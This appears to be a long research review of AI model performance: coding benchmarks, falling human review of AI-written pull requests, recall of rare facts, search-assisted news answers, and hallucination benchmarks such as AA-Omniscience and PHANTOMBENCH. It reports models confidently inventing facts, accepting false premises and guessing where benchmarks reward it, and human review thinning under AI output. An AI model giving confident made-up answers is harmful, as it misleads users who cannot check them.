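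Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the test harder in October. The tasks require larger changes, and more of the criteria cover requirements that a competent programmer would infer from the request. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a neighboring part has the same bug, the model should fix both.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
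|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The models scored within about ten points of each other on the earlier version, but the best and worst are 28 points apart on the new one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%. This is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A failed solution scores zero and a passing one can still lose points for style, so at least 45.5% of its changes must have met every blocking criterion.

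Cognition sells a coding agent. A language model judges some of the criteria, which partly reflect one maintainer's taste. The task authors tried to limit this by writing valid alternative solutions and loosening any criterion that wrongly rejected them. The low scores also depend on deliberately short requests, and Cognition considers models very good at following long, careful specifications. A team can therefore probably get better results by writing down the conventions it normally leaves unsaid.

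### More code, less review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before they merge it.

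The firm reached the goal in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they first started using AI, and the gain grew to about 50% with experience. The additional pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The gain was concentrated in newer projects and barely present in old ones.

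The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The firm also paid for unlimited use, and He and colleagues consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the number of follow-up fixes rose. This is good evidence that there was no large increase in broken code, but weaker evidence of quality, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and people were looking less closely. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review soon covered more changes than human review did.

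*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI. Pull requests with traces of AI use were less likely to receive a human review, typically by 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen for both groups, to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use and to 46% for the others. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little stake in a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did.

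A count of pull requests also doesn't show how much useful software a firm produces. He et al. call it only a proxy for productivity. Someone still has to decide what to build, fit the pieces together and take responsibility for the result.

### Strong drafts, moderate finished work

When the material is in the context and the requirements are written out, leading models reliably produce documents in the right form that cover most of what the reader needs. They are similarly strong at writing code to a precise specification. They are only moderately good at meeting every requirement at once, keeping unsupported claims out of a long text, and inferring what a colleague would take for granted. This assessment doesn't apply if a needed fact is missing from the context and the model can't search for it.

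Memos and C++ are both common in pretraining data, which helps explain why models write them well. Data frequency explains the failures less well, since the LOG_WARNING mistake occurred in ordinary C++ and the clauses that the models missed or misreported were in the lawyers' contracts. The tests also don't isolate conflicts between sources. The failures most resemble those in long sums, where small risks of error add up. A program can do the sum instead, but no such tool exists for a legal memo, because a reviewer has to read the contracts to know that a clause is missing, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save.

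## Answering questions about obscure facts

The riskiest sentence in the manager's summary was the one about the competitor's revenue, which the model had to recall. How well a model recalls a fact depends heavily on how often people have written about it. Many pages mention that Dante came from Florence, but few name the bassist who helped to found the Scottish band Love and Money. Models more often get questions like the one about the bassist wrong, even though they are no more complicated than questions about Dante.

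### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) gave the data-frequency explanation its present form in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They mainly used the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, whose training data are public. They used software to mark the people, places and other entities in 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text. For each quiz question, they then counted the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

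Counting the documents that mention both entities gives only a rough measure. In a sample of 300 such documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no use. The count still predicts accuracy better than the number of documents about one entity. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about just one of them no longer predicted accuracy. A model can be trained on many documents about Dante and many about Florence without learning how the two are connected.

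The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. That is roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase, so doubling the number of documents about a rare fact would add only about 3 points.

The wording of questions about rare facts probably doesn't make them harder to answer, since human raters who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest related documents. But the raters didn't have to remember the facts, so their results are little evidence of how hard the facts are to remember.

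A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection. They then grouped questions by how many relevant documents the collection held, sampled 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to the sampled questions (about 30% of the collection) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few.

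Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the drop. The second model also had less training, but this made it only slightly worse overall. The experiment is good evidence that having more relevant documents makes answers more accurate. But it compares all of the documents with none, so it does not show how much accuracy changes between 10 documents and 10,000.

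In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a Wikipedia page's monthly views to estimate how often its subject is discussed, instead of counting mentions directly. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions. On the 4,000 about the least popular subjects, the best GPT-3 model got 19% right, barely more than the 16% of a much smaller 20-billion-parameter model. Size mostly helped with popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, over 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM model.

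### Encoded facts and known facts

A model may answer wrongly in these tests because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but didn't recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes. They ran their test, WikiProfile, on 13 models, using 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages.

A model answers each question eight times. The question's score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out partial answers and refusals. Two definitions follow:

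- A model *encodes* a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears.
- A model *knows* a fact if it scores above 0.5 on all four of the questions that don't supply this text. Two ask for the answer in the direction of the original sentence and two ask in reverse.

Calderon and colleagues test knowledge both with and without thinking, but they always run the encoding tasks without it, because a thinking model might work out the answer from other facts.

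One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed Love and Money. The tasks below are paraphrased from WikiProfile, but the scores are invented.

| Task | What the model receives | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding, completion | The Wikipedia text, cut off just before Paterson's name | 7 of 8 |
| Encoding, question | The same text, ending in a question about the bassist | 8 of 8 |
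| Direct | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three ex-members of Friends Again? | 6 of 8 |
| Direct, reworded | The same question in everyday language | 6 of 8 |
| Reverse | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three ex-members of Friends Again? | 3 of 8 |
| Reverse, reworded | The same question in everyday language | 4 of 8 |

This model encodes the fact but does not know it, because it answers neither reverse question correctly more than half the time. If thinking raised both reverse scores to five or more and the direct scores held up, the model would know the fact only with thinking.

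The next table gives actual results as percentages of all the facts. The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8% | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% |
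| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode nearly every fact, but when they answer without thinking, they fail to recall 26% and 34% of the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. The small Gemma model mostly lacks the facts. The larger one encodes far more, but also has many more encoded facts that it can't recall.

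The definitions widen the gap, because a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. Someone who asks a single direct question will therefore see fewer failures than the headline figure suggests. Even so, GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for 17% of the facts it had just reproduced from context.

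The reverse questions also support the idea of lost keys. With four options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. The models could usually recognise the connection between Paterson and the band in both directions, so a failure to name the band doesn't mean they had stored the fact in only one direction.

### Popularity and thinking

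Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones. The gap was 5 points for encoding and 21 for recall. The recall gap often exceeded 25 points in other leading models.

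Rare facts are still the ones that models get wrong, as the data-frequency explanation predicts, but for these facts and models the reason is mostly that the models have trouble retrieving what they have stored. This is likely because popular facts appear in many wordings and contexts, so a new question about them is more likely to resemble something in the training data. A rare fact may appear in only one or two sentences, so little in the training data resembles a question that asks about it differently.

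Gemini 3 Pro's results also suggest how much models have improved since PopQA. It had encoded and could directly recall about 60% of the rare facts, while GPT-3 correctly answered 19% of PopQA's least popular questions. Gemini's facts counted only if it succeeded on four questions. The comparison is approximate because the two tests use different facts.

Thinking before answering helps models most with the facts they are worst at recalling directly. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Across the models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. This is surprising because recalling a fact, such as the name of a band's bassist, takes no calculation or chain of deductions.

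Calderon and colleagues considered several reasons why thinking helps models recall facts. It mostly seems to help a model reach facts it has already stored. For instance, while trying to recall where Oasis first performed, a model may generate details about the band's early days in Manchester, and these bring back the name of the club. A model might also infer the answer from related facts, but thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model did not encode. Thinking might also make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is right by luck, but variety alone can't explain why the share of correct answers to the same question rose in models trained to think.

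Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't have the same effect if the model hasn't been trained to think. When asked to reason this way, most of the Gemma models were more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but they were less consistent.

### How much of the long tail is on Wikipedia

The finding that leading models encode at least 95% of facts comes from a test of facts that models were likely to have stored. Calderon and colleagues chose such facts so that they could test small models too. They drew them from Wikipedia page summaries of at least 50 words and kept only those with a single clear answer that a search engine confirmed. Developers also tend to favor Wikipedia when they assemble training data, so even a little-read Wikipedia page is a better source for a model than most of the web.

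Many obscure things have no Wikipedia page, so the "rare" facts in WikiProfile are rare only among those Wikipedia covers. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, found 426,449 rivers in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, but only 40,914 of them, about a tenth, had an English Wikipedia page. More than half of those pages were only stubs.

The same models do much worse on a harder set of questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) selected 1,000 mostly niche questions from an earlier OpenAI test and removed duplicates and disputed answers. One question asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride, a college basketball team, in the 2017–18 season. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3% right and GPT-5 got 50.9%. By comparison, with thinking, they passed the four required questions per fact for 79.6% and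 84.1% of the facts in WikiProfile.

Part of this difference is by design, because Haas and colleagues dropped questions that all the leading models answered correctly. Their test also doesn't measure whether a model has stored a fact, so the half that models missed could be facts they never stored, facts they stored but couldn't recall, or both. Recall is clearly the main problem for reasonably prominent Wikipedia facts. For a basketball player's statistics, or the opening year of a museum without a Wikipedia page, a model may well have nothing to recall, however long it reasons.

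### Rare subjects in long answers

People often ask for an overview instead of a single fact. Because an overview can leave some facts out, a model could include only what it recalls well and write less about an obscure river than about the Yangtze.

Braslavski and colleagues tested this on 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They divided each group into three tiers with equal total Wikipedia page views. The top tier of rivers contains only 81, including the Yangtze and the Jordan. A small language model split each answer into single claims and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia page. The table shows the share of claims in English answers that the page supported.

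| Model and subject | Most viewed | Middle | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5, disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-5, cars | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, rivers | 58% | 42% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B, disasters | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B, cars | 53% | 48% | 32% |

GPT-5's answers were hardly any shorter for obscure subjects. It made about 30 claims about a famous river and 27 about an obscure one, but the page supported only half of the claims about the obscure river.

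A claim about an obscure subject may be true even if the subject's page doesn't support it, because such pages tend to be short and leave things out. When the checker could also use Wikipedia search results, the gap between GPT-5's scores for famous and obscure rivers shrank from 24 points to 13. The extra pages confirmed more claims about obscure rivers, but they also lowered the score for famous ones, apparently because they distracted the checker. The true gap is therefore hard to determine from these scores.

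River lengths provide a more direct check because Wikidata lists them as numbers. Llama's average error rose from 6.6% for the most-viewed rivers to 63.4% for the least-viewed ones. GPT-5's rose from 10.1% to 16.9%, although it was lowest, at 3.8%, in the middle tier. Wikidata also has errors, such as a length of 1.6 miles for the Chicago River where Wikipedia gives 156. Still, GPT-5, the larger model, was much less sensitive to popularity.

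Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, likewise found that the effect of popularity depends on the model. They asked three models to list everything they could about each of 600 Wikipedia subjects, then compared each list with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. Precision is the share of a model's statements that these documents support. Coverage is the share of the documents' facts that appear in the model's list.

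| Model | Precision, least to most popular | Coverage, least to most popular |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% to 79% | 24% to 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51% to 63% | 26% to 36% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51% to 54% | 8% to 8% |

GPT-5.4's answers contained less information about obscure subjects than about well-known ones but were nearly as accurate. DeepSeek V3.2's answers about obscure subjects contained less information and were wrong more often. Llama 4 Scout's answers barely differed, but only because they contained so little information about any subject.

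GPT-5.4's steady precision seems to contradict GPT-5's sharp drop on rivers. The instructions may explain some of the difference. Giordano and Razniewski told the models to return an empty list if they did not know the subject, and said that five or ten facts could be enough for a less popular subject. The two tests also measure popularity differently, one by page views and the other by the number of Wikidata statements.

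Low coverage doesn't prove that a model lacks the facts. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at low reasoning effort but for 15 at high effort. At high effort, it also listed about twice as many facts per subject. Some models also invent facts instead of declining to answer. Llama 4 Scout made claims about 91 of 100 nonexistent subjects, while GPT-5.4 did so for 22. The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures this tendency to guess separately from knowledge.

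### What search repairs and what it leaves

Search removes most of these errors when the answer is easy to find. The models that got about half of SimpleQA Verified right from stored knowledge get nearly perfect scores with tools switched on, according to Haas and colleagues. The questions suit a search engine well because each has a known web page with the answer, and Haas and colleagues had removed questions on which sources clearly disagreed.

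News is a harder test because the facts are too recent to be in the pretraining data and may appear in only a few places. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models with web search from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they generated 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A typical question asked where and when police said a car crash had happened.

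| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead means little. Without search, accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. Guessing among five options would give 20%, and general knowledge of the people and places involved probably explains the rest.

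Giving the models a list of possible answers also helped. On a separate day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the list. Accuracy across all the models fell from 87% to about 71% when they had to write the answer themselves. The drop was 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy without the list is a better guide to ordinary use, where nobody supplies one.

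Most errors came from the search. In 39% of them the model found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it found a source on the right topic but with different details. It misread the correct source in only 3%. Three language models assigned these categories and all agreed on just over half of the cases, so the exact shares are uncertain, but misreading clearly caused few of the errors.

One question, for example, asked what share of the world's merchant sailors come from India. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language sources gave 10% to 12%, and models answered from the English sources. These answers count as wrong on the test because the question comes from the BBC article, but to a reader they are more a sign of disagreement between sources than of invention. Conflicting evidence could therefore explain some of the errors, although the model may have seen only one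 side of the conflict.

### Rare facts and search engines

All six models did worst in Hindi. Their combined accuracy was 79%, against 89% to 91% in each of the other languages. They wrote fluent Hindi, but when answering Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Many of the failures were on questions about village-level incidents, local administration or statements by people the English-language media rarely cover.

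The test probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Suzgun and colleagues sent every request from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the search results. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories, which were harder in every language. But Hindi still trailed when the researchers compared stories on the same topic, such as education.

These results suggest that data frequency still matters when a model can search, but the relevant measure becomes the number of findable pages. Kandpal and colleagues found a mild version of this effect in 2022. Retrieval made their models much less dependent on the number of relevant pretraining documents, but the retrieval systems worked somewhat better when more relevant documents existed. A fact that appears on a single local page is hard for a model to memorise, and a search engine can also easily miss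 it.

Publishers can also limit which sources a model reaches, as the BBC does by restricting automated access to its site. Grok 4 cited BBC articles in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Most models therefore had to find the same facts elsewhere, which is usually possible for a major story but less often for a minor one.

Retrieval can make answers worse. Mallen and colleagues found that adding a retrieved passage greatly helped with questions about rare subjects, but sometimes misled large models on questions about popular subjects that they would have answered correctly from stored knowledge. Retrieving passages only for less popular subjects gave better results. Their simple system always supplied one passage, so the risk may be smaller with current assistants, which can read several pages and search again.

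A mistake in the question is harder to fix. Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered 100 of the English news questions so that each contained a false detail. In one case, the BBC had reported the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation. The researchers also added an answer option for insufficient information, but models that only matched the number chose 53%.

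| Model | Noticed the false detail | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The same four models scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions. Deliberately misleading questions are a harsher test than most users' questions, but people do mix up names and dates, especially on unfamiliar subjects. Claude's results are less bad than the second column suggests, because a user who reads that a detail is wrong can correct the question and ask again. GPT-5 usually gave no such warning, so a user would have needed to know the fact already to spot the error.

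## Admitting that an answer is not known

When a model can't recall or look up an obscure fact, the most useful response is to decline to answer. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how much a model can recall and how often it guesses when it can't.

### Scoring right, wrong and missing answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions from six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and they were meant to have short, exact answers that only an expert would know. Models had no documents or tools and were instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

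One question in the test is the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model responds that it isn't certain of the value, the response counts as not attempted. Besides accuracy, the test measures a hallucination rate, which is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were incorrect, partially correct or not attempted. It also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which runs from −100 to 100.

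A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so such a model would have ranked fourth. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. It leaves out questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the leading models. Most models score lower on it, but only because the questions changed. The table shows the three best results on each measure at the start of November. Claude Fable 5.1 appears twice for accuracy because Artificial Analysis tested it at several thinking settings.

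| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon came out later that month, too late for this ranking. The Claude results also include some answers from a second model. Safety filters on the earlier Claude Fable 5 sent 9% of the test's questions to Claude Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

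### Why the most accurate model is not the safest

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy but doesn't appear among the models with the lowest hallucination rates. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered about 68 − 46 = 22% incorrectly. Since it didn't give a correct answer to 32% of the questions, its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. The published figures are rounded, so the rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured it at 72.6% on the older questions.

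The same arithmetic works for the Gemini models. If Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is *c*, then its net score is *c* − 0.11(1 − *c*) = 0.54, so *c* is about 58.5%. Gemini 4 Argon isn't in the top three for net score, so it scored at most 46 and its accuracy is at most about 49%. Out of 1,000 questions, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
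|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 585 | 45 | 370 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 490 | 20 to 40 | at least 490 | 4% |

Fable 5.1 is the most likely of the three to answer correctly. But when it doesn't, it gives a wrong answer about two times in three, compared with one time in nine for Carbon and one in 25 for Argon. A user usually can't tell in advance which questions a model will get right. Excluding partial answers, about 76% of Fable 5.1's answers are right, compared with about 93% of Carbon's.

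Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters. If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses *L* points, Fable 5.1 scores 680 − 220*L* on these questions and Carbon scores 585 − 45*L*. Carbon scores higher when *L* exceeds about 0.54. Argon's extra caution would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer lost at least about 4 points.

A newer model can answer more questions correctly without being more trustworthy. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the share of older questions answered correctly rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 18 more correct answers and 18 more wrong ones. Part of the rise in the hallucination rate comes from its denominator, which includes only questions the model did not answer correctly. Fable 5.1 had fewer of these, so its rate would have risen to about 67% even with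 no additional wrong answers.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 5, which was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8 but had a hallucination rate 14 points higher, at 50%. Hallucination rates for Google's models fell. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported 91% for that model in December 2025, less than a year before Carbon and Argon reached 11% and 4%. The questions changed, but not enough to explain such a drop. How often a model guesses evidently depends a great deal on how its developer trains it.

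### How pretraining leads to guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing back to pretraining. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting, because it gives every statement a probability, and a program can label as true whatever lies above a cutoff. A model that sorts badly must also write false statements:

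error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses to a question and |E| is the number of false ones. For a birthday there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so this term is only about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to responses above the cutoff and how often those responses occur in real text. Pretraining rewards matching the text, so it pushes δ towards zero.

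If a person's birthday never appears in the data, nothing there distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The sorting error for such birthdays is therefore high, and so is the error rate. Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many birthdays are missing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the data indicates how many are missing.

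This share is roughly the lower bound on hallucinations described at the start of the report, but the full theorem subtracts two corrections, which matter when there are few data. Suppose the data contain *N* = 100 million statements of birthdays, 20 million of which are the only mention of that birthday. The corrections are 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points, and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, or 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model should hallucinate on at least 18% of birthdays. With 1 million statements and the same 20% share, the second correction grows to 11.8 points and the minimum falls below 8%.

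*Innovation* (2026) points out a weakness in an earlier version of the bound, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That version's error term grows with the size of the training data, so the bound guarantees nothing once the data set is large enough. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by making a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen statements. The newer theorem doesn't have this problem, since its corrections shrink as the data grow, but it assumes that every correct answer is random and unrelated to the others. This is nearly true of birthdays but less true of a museum's opening year, which a model can narrow down from the kind of museum and the history of the town.

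Rarity also can't explain every invented fact. Kalai and colleagues concede that book and article titles usually appear many times in the data, yet models are known for inventing them. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. As the previous section showed, models also fail to recall facts that they have stored. The theorem sets a minimum for errors after pretraining and doesn't rule out other causes.

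The minimum doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would imitate human text poorly, but post-training can make a model behave more like it.

### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails to teach models to admit that they don't know an answer, because developers choose and improve models using tests that reward guessing. Under the scoring rule from the start of the report, which deducts *L* points for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*).

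| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% |
| 1 (AA-Omniscience net score) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains hallucinations.

Accuracy counts a declined question the same as a wrong answer, which can affect how models rank. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while its GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one point, subtracting 0.05 points per error would reverse the order.

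In their later paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a simple safeguard. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and declines if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table gives results on a scale where 100 is perfect. The net score uses a penalty of 1. For the last column, the prompt also explained how the test scored errors and abstentions.

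| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score | Net score with safeguard | With safeguard and stated scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy but raised the net score for all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Explaining the scoring helped even without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. The models can therefore adjust their caution somewhat, but not enough. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

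This is good evidence that scoring by accuracy makes a cautious model look worse, but weaker evidence that it caused the guessing in today's models. Testing the second claim would require training the same model twice, once for accuracy and once for a score that penalizes errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how serious a mistake would be, so a model that is careful only when the prompt specifies a penalty would still guess in ordinary use.

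### Questions about things that do not exist

It is often hard to tell whether a model should have declined a question, because the model might have known the answer. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names to make 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that don't decline to answer.

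The wording of the question makes a large difference. The table shows hallucination rates for invented medical, scientific and legal terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium thinking) | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
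| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

Most of these models usually recognize that a term is invented when asked whether it exists, but are much more likely to accept it when the question assumes it exists. GPT-OSS wrongly confirmed that 2% of the invented terms existed, but when asked where they were discovered, it gave a place for 44%. Someone who comes across an unfamiliar term should therefore first ask whether it exists.

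The figures for meaning probably overstate the failure. "Levamisole dermatitis", one of the invented terms, has an obvious literal reading, since levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is a skin inflammation. Explaining it is less of an error than saying where it was discovered. Some of the terms may also be real, although removing the 4.6% that a web search flagged as existing didn't change the findings.

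Larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination rates mostly fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Specialized training had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model it was based on. But SaulLM 7B, a legal model, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

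Some low rates reflect a general tendency not to answer. The small Llama and Qwen models that declined most often on invented names also tended to decline more often on common, real ones. Responses that decline to answer can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 of them by hand and found false claims about related subjects in 11. For example, Qwen 3 8B correctly questioned an invented "Delta Air train crash" but then made up another incident.

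These results are relevant to real but obscure subjects because, across models and question types, the rate of declining on invented names correlated strongly with the rate on rare real names (0.78) and only weakly with the rate on common ones (0.31). So the number of times a name appears in the data influences when a model declines. But frequency can't explain why models differed enormously in how often they declined on the same invented names, since none of those names appeared in the data. Jung and Gonen also noticed that chat services with web search often declined correctly, probably because the search found nothing.

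### Confidence before and after post-training

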